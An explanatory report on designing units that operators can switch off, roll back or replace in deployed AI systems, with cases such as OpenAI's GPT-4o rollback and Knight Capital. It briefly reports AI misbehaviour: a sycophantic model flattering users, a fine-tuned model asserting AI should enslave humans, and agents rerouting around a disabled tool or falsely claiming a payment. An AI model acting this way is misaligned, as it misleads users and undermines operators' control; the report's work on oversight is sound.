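# Choosing units for switching off, rolling back or replacing deployed AI components

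## What can be switched off, rolled back or replaced

A deployed AI system is a model in everyday use, together with the software around it, the data that feed it and the people who act on its results. Such systems sometimes have faults that testing before release did not reveal. How much the operator then has to take out of use depends largely on choices made long before about which parts can be controlled separately. If a chatbot's web browsing has its own control, the operator can stop the browsing and leave the rest running. Without that control, the operator must either take the whole chatbot offline or leave the fault in place.

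A *unit of fallback*, or unit for short, is the smallest piece that an operator can switch off, roll back or replace by itself. The *fallback* is whatever does the work afterwards, or the state the system enters. Units range from coarse (a whole system) to fine (one function or one situation), depending on how much they take out of use. *Selectivity* is the ability to remove only the faulty part and leave the rest working.

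A *kill switch* is a control, prepared in advance, that takes a unit out of use without anyone having to build new software. The name suggests one red button for everything, but kill switches come in many widths. The examples in TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* run from blocking a coding agent's access to a single code repository to disabling a customer-support agent outright. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.)

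Operators tend not to have a stop prepared in advance. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 35 of the incidents with highly autonomous systems, a stop would have been possible but did not exist. The missing element was technical in 30 of these and legal in five. The breakdown is exploratory and the numbers are small, but nearly all the technical gaps involved vehicles, robots and software agents, for which it is hardest to improvise a stop.

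### What each action needs beforehand

A component can be switched off only if the situation without it is tolerable. A hospital can switch off software that puts urgent scans at the top of the reading queue, because radiologists can still read the scans in order of arrival. Switching off software that does the second reading of every scan is harder if the people who used to do those readings have moved to other work.

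Rollback returns a component to an earlier version that is known to work, so it only fixes faults that the new version introduced. It requires a saved copy of the earlier version and of everything it depended on, not just the model file. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a review of engineering practices, recommends a register that links each version of a model to its data, code and configuration, and to the versions of the ordinary software it worked with. It also describes phased deployment, in which the new version starts with a subset of users while the old one keeps running, so that the operator can quickly switch those users back. Safe rollback can later become impossible if, for instance, other software comes to rely on something only the new version does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore includes a rule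 that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown.

Replacing a component requires a substitute that somebody has tested in the job. The substitute may be another model, a set of simple rules or a person. The AI developer Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a replacement built in. According to Perez, classifiers diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

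Switching off, rolling back and replacing a component need separate preparation, and preparing for one helps little with the others. In its internal Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) asks development teams to document a rollback plan, the support for turning features off, and the process for updating each model. Teams must also record how long each of these changes takes to reach every endpoint (every place the system runs). For failures that a team can foresee but not design out, the Standard requires a fallback option and a record of how long it takes to invoke. Without these times, a switch that takes two days to reach every hospital could look the same on a diagram as one that takes a minute.

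### The units, from coarse to fine

We can compare the possible units using a hypothetical hospital tool that checks chest X-rays for 40 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. The findings come in four groups of ten.

| Unit | In the X-ray tool | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Everything the hospital buys from this vendor | Products from other vendors |
| System | The X-ray tool | The vendor's other products |
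| Model version | Last month's update | The tool, on its earlier version |
| Feature group | The ten lung findings | The other 30 findings |
| Single function | Collapsed lung | The other 39 findings |
| Condition | X-rays from portable machines at the bedside | All 40 findings on all other X-rays |
| User group | Results sent to the emergency department | All 40 findings for other departments |

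The supplier is on the list because a customer can lose it without choosing to. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends designing business processes that survive a vendor being forced offline.

Units can be defined by which part stops, or by when or for whom it stops. The table follows the first approach from the supplier down to the single function, while the second gives conditions and user groups. The order is only rough where the two meet, since a condition that covers half of all X-rays stops far more work than switching off detection of a single finding. An operator can also combine the two and stop collapsed-lung detection on bedside X-rays alone, which is about as small as a unit gets.

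A system may allow operators to switch off a model version but not access for a particular group of users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic had no way to partition access by nationality, according to Perez, so it switched off the next unit that was sure to include everyone the order covered. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the specific safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

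"The whole system" is also a vaguer unit than it sounds, at least for agents. Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agent, and every one of them leaves something going:

- Stopping the model ends new output, but other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued.
- After the loss of one tool, the agent's program may retry, substitute another tool or find another route.
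- Someone can restart the program on another server after its own server goes down, and in the meantime the model remains available to everyone else who calls it.
- Shutting down the model's servers leaves the program running, with its requests to tools already out.
- Withholding the processors is a further option in principle, though export controls govern who may acquire chips and not what the chips do afterwards.
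- Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators will want.

None of these can recall a message already sent or reverse a payment already made. Different firms usually control the different sites, so laws that require a "stop" as if it could happen in one place are hard to apply. Anyone who lists "system" as a unit therefore has to say which sites it covers and who acts at each.

Two terms in the table have confusing second meanings. A feature group is a set of user-facing functions that an operator switches together, like the ten lung findings. Machine-learning papers also use the phrase for a set of input variables that come from one source and fail together, such as all the readings from one blood-test machine. *Input group* is the safer name for those. "Condition" is more confusing, because in medicine it normally means a disease. Switching off a condition could mean that the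 tool stops looking for pneumonia or that it stops running on bedside X-rays. Calling the disease a *finding* lets "condition" refer only to the situation in which the tool runs, such as a place, the weather, a patient group or the topic of a request.

### A list for frontier models

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a detailed list of such options for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They drew heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, in particular an appendix on safety controls for deployment. Their list applies to models that a developer keeps on its own servers and lets others reach through an interface. Once the model's files are public, most of these restrictions are unenforceable. The list has five categories:

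1. **Users.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps an allowlist of those who retain access when everyone else loses it.
2. **Frequency.** The developer caps the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users or of applications built on the model.
3. **Capabilities.** Options include filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account at once, withdrawing customers' ability to retrain it, and limiting how far it can act by itself.
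4. **Uses.** The developer prohibits high-stakes applications, offers only narrower versions of the model, or cuts its access to tools such as web browsing.
5. **Shutdown.** This runs from removal from the market, through powering off the machines, to destroying the model and a ban on redeployment until an independent review.

Most of these match a row in the table of units. The frequency limits do not, because they take no part out of use. They limit how often every function can be used, which reduces the scale of a harm even when no one knows which function causes it. Removing a dangerous skill by further training, listed under capabilities, is not a switch in the sense used above, because it means building a new version and then replacing the old one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that one common training method only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the skill in place.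 In a market removal, the developer may withdraw only the current version, or earlier versions as well if it is unclear that going back to one would solve the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues favor having many options because of developers' incentives. Customers come to depend on a model, so a full shutdown breaks their applications, may lead to deaths in some industries, and sends business to competitors. A developer whose only option is shutdown will therefore hesitate. Targeted restrictions do less damage downstream, which makes it easier to act, even early as a precaution. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. O'Brien and colleagues point to two quick shutdowns, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, and note that neither had many dependent users yet. The events of June 2026 fit the argument rather better. Anthropic complied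 with the order, but much of the dispute was about its breadth, as Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

In one invented scenario, a narrow restriction is enough. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes home-built agents practical for the first time. Some are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government and in the theft of chip designs. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already listed as safety-critical, such as emergency services and energy firms. It also contacts safety-critical customers who were not on the list to discuss fallback systems. Several months later, after the culprits have been identified and further restrictions are in place, it lifts the restored limit.

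The other scenario ends in full removal. Someone leaks one company's powerful model, and attackers use it to get past a second company's filters faster than that company can patch them. The second company's model starts to give out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open for its listed customers, but decides against it because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts and continue from there. It cuts off everyone's access and helps customers move to weaker systems or human operators, starting with safety-critical customers.

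The two stories differ in severity, but the more useful difference for a designer is whether the problem could cross the allowlist. An allowlist works as a boundary only if the problem cannot. In the first story, the listed customers used the model in narrow ways and had nothing to do with the misuse. In the second, the attackers could have used the list to choose which accounts to target.

### Switches for single capabilities

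O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers with one model and many customers. A hospital or a bank with one product has a more local need, to stop the one thing that is going wrong. Lu and colleagues describe a pattern for this, the *AI mode switcher*, which lets the user or operator activate or dismiss the AI component while the system is running. It can act as a kill switch, and it can come with a guard that lets the AI component run only within predefined conditions and a mechanism that returns the system to its state before the AI's decision took effect. (They call this mechanism the fallback, a narrower use of the word than the one above.) Their examples are Tesla's driver-assistance features, which drivers can enable and disable individually, and a Baidu minibus that switches to manual driving when the staff member on board brakes.

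Later guidance for agents covers switching off individual tools. *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, calls it disproportionate to take an entire agent offline over one misbehaving feature. It recommends switches at the gateway through which the agent reaches its tools, so that an operator can disable one tool during an incident without redeploying anything. Its more important advice is that every switch needs a defined fallback, such as keyword search in place of search by meaning, and that teams should test the fallback as seriously as the feature itself. Without a fallback, switching off a misbehaving feature crashes the agent. AWS also suggests an alarm on how often the fallback runs, since a rise can reveal a failing feature that nobody has switched off.

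In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Gupta counted six kinds of switch inside one agent: the version of its standing instructions, its tools, the model behind it, its memory, its degree of autonomy, and a kill switch for any of these parts or for the whole agent. Turning down autonomy leaves every function in place and changes only who approves the actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies abroad, recommends rolling back an agent's autonomy and access after failures, and designing agents to keep working partially when some functions fail.

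Not all platform-level lists include a way to switch off a single function. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four steps: slow down access, suspend one customer or workspace, retire a model version, and terminate the platform. A customer who wants to stop only one function has to build that switch on its own side.

### What a finer unit costs

Suppose that hospital staff check 400 of the X-ray tool's outputs each day, where an output is the tool's answer on one finding in one X-ray. The checks are spread evenly over the 40 findings, and the tool's normal error rate is 2%. If collapsed-lung detection goes wrong, switching off the whole tool discards 39 findings that still work, switching off its group of ten discards nine, and switching off the single finding discards none. But staff make only 100 checks a day for each group and ten for each finding. They normally see about eight errors a day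 across the tool, two in a group, and one every five days for a single finding, so a fault in a finer unit takes longer to notice. Several findings may also share the cause of the fault, and switching off only one would then leave the others faulty. Separate switches for 40 findings also need 40 fallbacks, which can combine in far more ways than anyone can test. Coarse units are therefore easier to monitor, test and rely on when time is short, although they discard more working findings. Fine units avoid that loss only if the operator can tell which unit is faulty and the fault is confined to it.

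## Finding which parts can be separated

A box on an architecture diagram is not necessarily a unit of fallback. A part is a unit only if the rest of the system still works while that part is off, or while it is a version behind. A part can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that a single neural network produces all 40 findings in the hospital's X-ray tool. The vendor can hide the answer on collapsed lungs and keep showing the other 39, so switching off works. Going back to last month's collapsed-lung detection alone does not work, because last month's version is a whole network that produces all 40 findings. (The vendor could run both networks and take that one answer from the old one, but this roughly doubles the computing.)

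A component can be separated only if the rest of the system still works safely without it. For example, a chatbot will run without the filter that checks its answers, but few operators would want to run it that way.

### A procedure for finding the units

An operator can find the units in four steps:

1. List the components.
2. Mark what each component shares with others, such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), prompts, data, settings, indexes or computing capacity.
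3. Mark who uses each component's output.
4. Merge whatever must change together into one unit.

A second hypothetical hospital system is an assistant that answers staff questions from the hospital's treatment guidelines. It searches the guidelines for relevant passages, and a language model rented from a supplier writes an answer from them. The search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An index holds the numbers for every passage. When a question comes in, the embedding model converts it too, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

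The list of components should include everything that has its own version or setting, and nothing smaller. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted 11,508 software packages behind 48 open-source projects that AI systems commonly use. Nobody can assess those one by one, so the list can include them as a single item, the server image that contains them. Prompts and settings are easier to overlook because they don't look like software.

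Many dependencies between components are undocumented. Cesarano and Monperrus give three examples. An adapter (a small add-on that adjusts a model) needs the exact model it was trained on. An index is valid only with the embedding model that produced its numbers. A prompt relies on the model's answers having a certain format. Breaking one of these dependencies causes no error message, but the system gives worse results. Sharing a prompt can also tie functions together. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* describes teams that keep adding instructions to a prompt, such as not to promise refunds, until nobody can edit it safely.

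Users of a component's output can be just as hard to find. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the example of a model that a company builds to sort support requests by judging the mood of customer messages. A marketing team quietly starts using the results too. If the support team switches the model off, marketing reports that the support team didn't know about will also break. Access restrictions are the best protection, since they require each new user to ask first.

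For the guideline assistant, the first three steps might give this table:

| Component | Tied to | Off by itself? | A version behind by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | System prompt and answer filter, both tuned to it | No, nothing else writes answers | No |
| System prompt | Language model | No | Only if someone has tested the old prompt with the current model |
| Answer filter | Language model | No, answers would go out unchecked | Only if someone has tested the old filter with the current model |
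| Embedding model | Index | No, the search needs it | No, the index would not match |
| Index | Embedding model | No, the search needs it | Yes, if the same embedding model built it |
| Dose calculator | Nothing | Yes, if the assistant then declines dose questions | Yes |

After merging, the six components make three units: the model with its prompt and filter, the embedding model with its index, and the dose calculator. The hospital can switch off the embedding model and index together if keyword search replaces them.

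A rented language model is harder to roll back than the operator's own components, because the supplier may change it. *LLM Code Smells*, a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, recommends naming a fixed, dated version of the model instead of a general name such as "gpt-4o", which can point to a new version at any time. Without a fixed version, or once the supplier retires it, an operator can roll back its own prompts and filters but not the model they were tuned to. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test of recognizing prime numbers in which GPT-4's score dropped from 84% to 51% within three months, and customers had no earlier version to return to.

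An operator can look up what to restore in a register of versions like the one Lu and colleagues recommend. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a "lockfile" that also lists which components belong together, so that software can detect a mismatch. Restoring the files does not guarantee the old behavior, which, according to *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), also depends on the text-generation settings and on the hardware and software that run the model. A restored system is therefore worth testing on questions whose earlier answers are on record.

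### Several changes in one model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

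OpenAI could not remove the thumbs-up signal after training, because its effects were spread through the same weights as the effects of the other changes. Removing it would have meant training another model. Short of taking GPT-4o offline, the only units OpenAI could change or replace were the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, and the whole model version.

OpenAI used both a system prompt change and a full rollback. The GPT‑4o update started rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The extra day mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

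The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the leaked prompts from before and after the prompt change. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the sycophancy and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Changing one unit can reduce a symptom whose cause is in another, so an improvement after a prompt change is not a good reason to cancel a rollback.

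The rollback also discarded anything useful in the update. OpenAI could have kept more options by releasing the changes one at a time and saving a version after each. Three changes would then need three new versions, whereas covering every combination would take seven. A weakness of releasing in sequence is that if changes only do harm together, withdrawing the latest one may stop the problem even though the earlier ones contributed to it.

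Changes outside the model are easier to withdraw separately. In spring 2026 users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes around the models:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that, through a bug, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
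- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It removed the line on 20 April, after tests that deleted prompt lines and measured the effect.

Anthropic could undo each change without touching the others or the model weights, but still took 34 days to reverse the change in reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Separable parts allow a precise repair once someone knows which part is at fault, but they don't make the faulty part easier to identify.

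### Why one network resists separation

The problem with GPT-4o is an old one in machine learning. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls it *entanglement* and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one input change and the team retrains the model, the weights on all the other inputs may change too. Adding or removing an input, or adjusting a training setting, can have the same effect. One remedy the paper suggests is to use separate models where a problem divides naturally. For the X-ray tool, this could mean one network for each group of ten findings, at a higher cost.

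A large language model is even more entangled. The same weights help produce poems, medical advice and computer code, so training it on one kind of task adjusts weights that other tasks use. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a developer can change a model's tone without changing anything else. They rewrote the model's side of 3,667 exchanges in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the result. Across four sets of questions on facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the probability of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users stated a false belief, it rose by 11 points. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did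 about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, rather than the extra training itself, seems to have caused the additional errors.

Changing one behaviour can also affect unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The new model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including the assertion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so not every narrow change has such broad effects, but Betley and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks a science that can predict which changes will.

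Developers can build networks whose parts are easier to separate. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a network and trained each mainly on one subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Switching off a module removes much of the network's ability in that subject. In a test on children's stories, the network with one topic's module on was almost as good at that topic as an ordinary network. With the module off, it was only as good as the ordinary network had been 61% of the way through its training. Switching off the module worked about as well as never training on the topic, since a network that had never seen the topic still reached 65% because general skill at writing stories carries over. The method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters (another word for weights), which are still small.

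This has to happen during the original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do something similar afterwards. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each piece of text. The researchers add new experts, train the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in them, and then delete them. In one model, the deletion lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, while a general knowledge score changed by less than 3 points. Some of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the old experts, so the researchers added a separate clean-up step.

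Both methods separate subjects, for which a developer can collect training data. It is unclear whether they would help with sycophancy, which can appear in an answer about any subject. Most operators rent or buy a finished model, so they could not use either method themselves.

### What can be cut around the network

An operator who cannot divide the network can still control what goes into it and what comes out:

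- **Prompts.** An operator can add or remove an instruction within minutes, but the model may not follow it reliably, and the change may affect other tasks.
- **Tools.** Without access to the payment system, an agent cannot make payments through it, however badly the model behaves. The model may still tell the customer that it has paid.
- **Routes.** Software in front of the model can send some requests elsewhere, for example all those on one topic. This depends on recognizing the requests correctly.
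- **Outputs.** The operator can hide or block one kind of answer, like the result on collapsed lungs. The network still computes it.

These cuts leave the ability inside the network. If the X-ray tool is wrong about collapsed lungs, hiding the result is enough because nobody will act on it. But if a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, someone may find a way around the block. Cuts at the tools are usually the hardest of the four to get around, since they don't depend on the model following instructions or a classifier being accurate.

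### Old code behind a reused switch

Ordinary software is easier to divide than a neural network, but its parts can also depend on each other in ways that make a rollback dangerous. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million this way on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

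Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

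In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no marker) that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and no second person checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. The router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

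The staff did not know which part was at fault. In one attempt to fix the problem, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers that had it. Power Peg was still on those servers, and flagged orders were still arriving. The orders now triggered Power Peg there, as they had on the eighth server, and the losses grew.

The procedure above would have put the flag and the code that reads it into one unit, because the flag had a different meaning in each version. To roll back safely, Knight had to stop the flagged orders before restoring the old code. Taking only the eighth server offline would have been the smallest effective cut, but nobody had made the diagnosis this required. Knight could have disconnected the whole router from the market without one. According to the SEC, Knight had no clear guidance for its staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Before the market opened,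 an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

When the SEC (2013) announced the Knight settlement, its official Daniel Hawke advised brokers to ask, for each component, what would happen if it malfunctioned. The Knight case suggests also asking what would happen if it were removed. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented the problem. Unused code belongs on the list of components as long as anything can still start it.

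### Faults that cross from one component to another

In AI systems with several components, a broken dependency between them often produces no error, so it can be harder to notice than Knight's fault was. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model, but the component that embeds users' questions kept using the old one. The average similarity between questions and the passages found for them fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of passages, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

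This is the tie between index and embedding model in the guideline assistant's table, and a rule requiring them to change together would have prevented the incident. Such silent failures made up 51% of the 150 incidents and took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

Paul and Nandy also tested ways of keeping a fault inside one component. They built a system of six components: a router for questions, a search engine, a component that re-sorts the search results, a language model, a set of tools, and a program that coordinates the rest. They introduced 23 kinds of fault and ran each 100 times with and without each protection.

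One protection was the *circuit breaker*, which stops calls to a component that keeps failing and returns a prepared fallback response. In these tests it tripped after five failures in 30 seconds. With circuit breakers, a fault reached an average of 0.4 components, compared with 3.8 without them. But a breaker that only counts error messages would not have detected the mismatched index, because the search never reported an error. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers also track quality, such as how relevant the search results are.

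The other was isolation, which gives each component its own share of memory, network connections and permitted calls to outside services. It cut the share of simultaneous requests that a fault affected from 78% to 28%, but increased peak memory use by 18%. Computing capacity belongs in step 2 of the procedure because two components that exchange no data may still fail together if one uses up what the other needs. In eight of ten timeout incidents in the study, one slow tool reduced the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

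These figures come from one test system, not from live use, and Paul and Nandy call them indicative. They also report that systems with at least three of their protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems that had only unstructured monitoring. They admit this is a weak baseline, since many teams already use standard methods for retrying failed calls. The company incidents came from a small number of organizations, so the 51% may not hold elsewhere.

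A circuit breaker can also make matters worse if it covers more than the faulty part. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, imagines a database that splits customers' records across three servers by first letter: A–H, I–R and S–Z. The A–H server is overloaded and calls to it start to fail. If one breaker covers the whole database and trips, customers on the other two servers lose a service that was working for them. If it does not trip, it does not help customers on the A–H server. A breaker for each server would avoid this, but the software that calls the database usually does not know how the records are divided. The team that runs the database does know, so it is better placed to decide where the breakers should go.

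## Preparing what takes over from each unit

Circuit breakers and kill switches only stop a component. Something else then has to do its work, or people have to manage without it. An operator therefore has to decide, for every unit, what happens when that unit is off. There are six basic answers:

| What takes over | Example | What the operator has to keep ready |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | Last month's X-ray model | The old model and everything it depended on |
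| A simpler model | A small model on the hospital's own computers | The small model, retested when the data change |
| Fixed rules | Keyword search in the treatment guidelines | Someone who keeps the rules up to date |
| A person | A radiologist who looks for collapsed lungs | Staff with the time and the skill |
| A safe stop | A delivery robot that puts down its load and parks | Power and controls for the manoeuvre |
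| Nothing | A guideline assistant that declines dose questions | A notice that the function is off |

A unit can be switched off without a replacement only if users know that nothing has taken over. Suppose the X-ray tool stops checking for collapsed lungs and leaves that line of its report blank. A radiologist could take the blank to mean that the lungs are fine. Printing "not checked" on that line would prevent this mistake.

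OpenAI has used both an earlier version and a simpler model as fallbacks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In March 2026 it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

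Fallbacks can also form a chain. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a system in which a remote language model plans observations for a Chinese solar telescope. If the connection fails, a smaller model at the station is supposed to take over. The telescope's older rule-based scheduler is next in line, followed by staff who operate the telescope by hand. The system leaves the remote model after three failed calls in a row, each limited to five seconds, and returns to it after a single successful call. An unstable connection could therefore make it switch back and forth.

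The fallback chain is weaker than it looks, because nobody has benchmarked the local model yet and the station still lacks the hardware for it. The rule-based scheduler is a safer choice, since it belongs to a control system that had already run for two and a half years.

### How fallbacks limit the number of units

Every fallback needs upkeep even if the operator never uses it. Suppose the hospital tests each fallback for its X-ray tool twice a year, and each test takes four hours. A single fallback for the whole tool needs eight hours of testing a year. Separate fallbacks for the four groups of findings need 32 hours, and separate fallbacks for all 40 findings need 320 hours, or about eight working weeks.

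Units can share a fallback, but then there is less reason to separate them. Suppose a hospital switches off its AI detector for collapsed lungs, so a radiologist has to open the X-ray to look for one. Checking for the other nine lung findings then takes little extra time. Keeping the detectors for those nine running would save hardly any work, so one switch for all ten may be enough, although the nine might still catch something the radiologist misses.

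A useful rule is to split a unit only if at least one of the parts gets a better or cheaper fallback than the whole unit had. Separating the dose calculator from the rest of the guideline assistant meets this condition. When only the calculator is off, the assistant can decline dose questions and answer everything else. If they were a single unit, keyword search would have to replace the whole assistant.

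### A fallback model for each missing input

Trustly, which processes payments directly from customers' bank accounts, uses models as fallbacks for other models. Its main model uses data from banks to estimate each payment's fraud risk. Trustly connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, and any of them may fail to deliver its data. If Trustly approved every payment it could not assess, fraudsters would benefit from each outage.

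The model's inputs fall into input groups, each of which can fail as a whole. Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, describe three steps for dealing with failures:

1. If an input group is missing or someone has marked it as faulty, the system sends the payment to a model that Trustly trained without that group.
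2. If a model does not respond in time, the system may call it again. This depends on the payment, the chance of another failure and the extra time it would take.
3. If no model responds, the payment application uses a small model inside its own code. This model needs fewer inputs and little memory.

An alternative to step 1 is to train the main model to handle gaps in its data. Polleti and colleagues prefer separate models because Trustly can measure their performance in advance. A model that never used the missing group performs the same during the outage as it did in testing, whereas it is hard to predict how much a gap will reduce the main model's performance.

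They illustrate step 2 with a limit of 300 milliseconds for the whole response. If the system waits 100 milliseconds for each attempt, it can call the model once and retry twice before reaching the limit. A longer wait makes each timeout less likely but allows fewer retries.

After the third attempt, there is no time left to call a fallback model either. The system can instead call the fallback at the same time as the main model, so that the fallback's score is ready if needed. Doing this for every payment would duplicate the whole workload to cover a few timeouts. Polleti and colleagues therefore suggest doing it only for some payments, such as large ones, where a missed fraud costs most.

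#### How much worse the fallbacks are

Polleti and colleagues compare the models by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. The curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect model and about equal to the share of payments that are fraudulent for a model that guesses at random.

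PR-AUC is more informative than accuracy when fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud.

The fallbacks for missing input groups scored at most 9.09% below the main model, while the model built into the application scored 58.06% below it. The paper does not specify whether these differences are relative. If they are, and the main model scored 0.60, the worst fallback for a missing input group would score about 0.55 and the built-in model about 0.25.

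Less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume is exposed to the built-in model, or fewer than one payment in ten million. This is reassuring about normal operation but not about a major outage. If Trustly handles 10 million payments a month, fewer than 12 a year are exposed to the built-in model, while a complete outage of one minute would affect about 230. The model has therefore probably had almost no use in the kind of emergency it exists for, when every payment would depend on it.

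#### How many models an operator needs

For each input group, Trustly trained a model to use if that group alone fails. If two groups fail together, none of these models has all its inputs. Covering every combination of failures with its own model would take many more models.

With N input groups, there are at most 2^N − 2 reduced models, not N! (N factorial) as Polleti and colleagues state. Each group is either in a model or not, which gives 2^N combinations. Two of these are excluded because one is the main model, which uses every group, and the other uses no inputs. N! counts the orders in which the groups can be arranged, but a model that uses A and B is the same as one that uses B and A. The mistake is easy to miss because the paper's example has three groups, and the two formulas agree for N = 2 and N = 3.

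| Input groups (N) | Reduced models (2^N − 2) | N! | Single-group models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 3,628,800 | 10 |

The correct number still roughly doubles with each additional group. But for N groups, N models are enough to cover every failure that leaves at least one group working. The operator trains one model for each group, using only that group's data, so the model for any surviving group can still run. Fewer than N would not be enough, because if only one group survives, the only model that can run is the one that uses that group alone.

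Single-group models may perform badly, however. If one of ten input groups failed, the operator would be left with a model that ignores eight of the nine that still work. Larger models are worth adding where they perform noticeably better. Polleti and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance and treating two models as equivalent if they differ by less than that. If a model that uses only C is equivalent to one that uses B and C, the operator keeps the smaller one, which also works when B fails.

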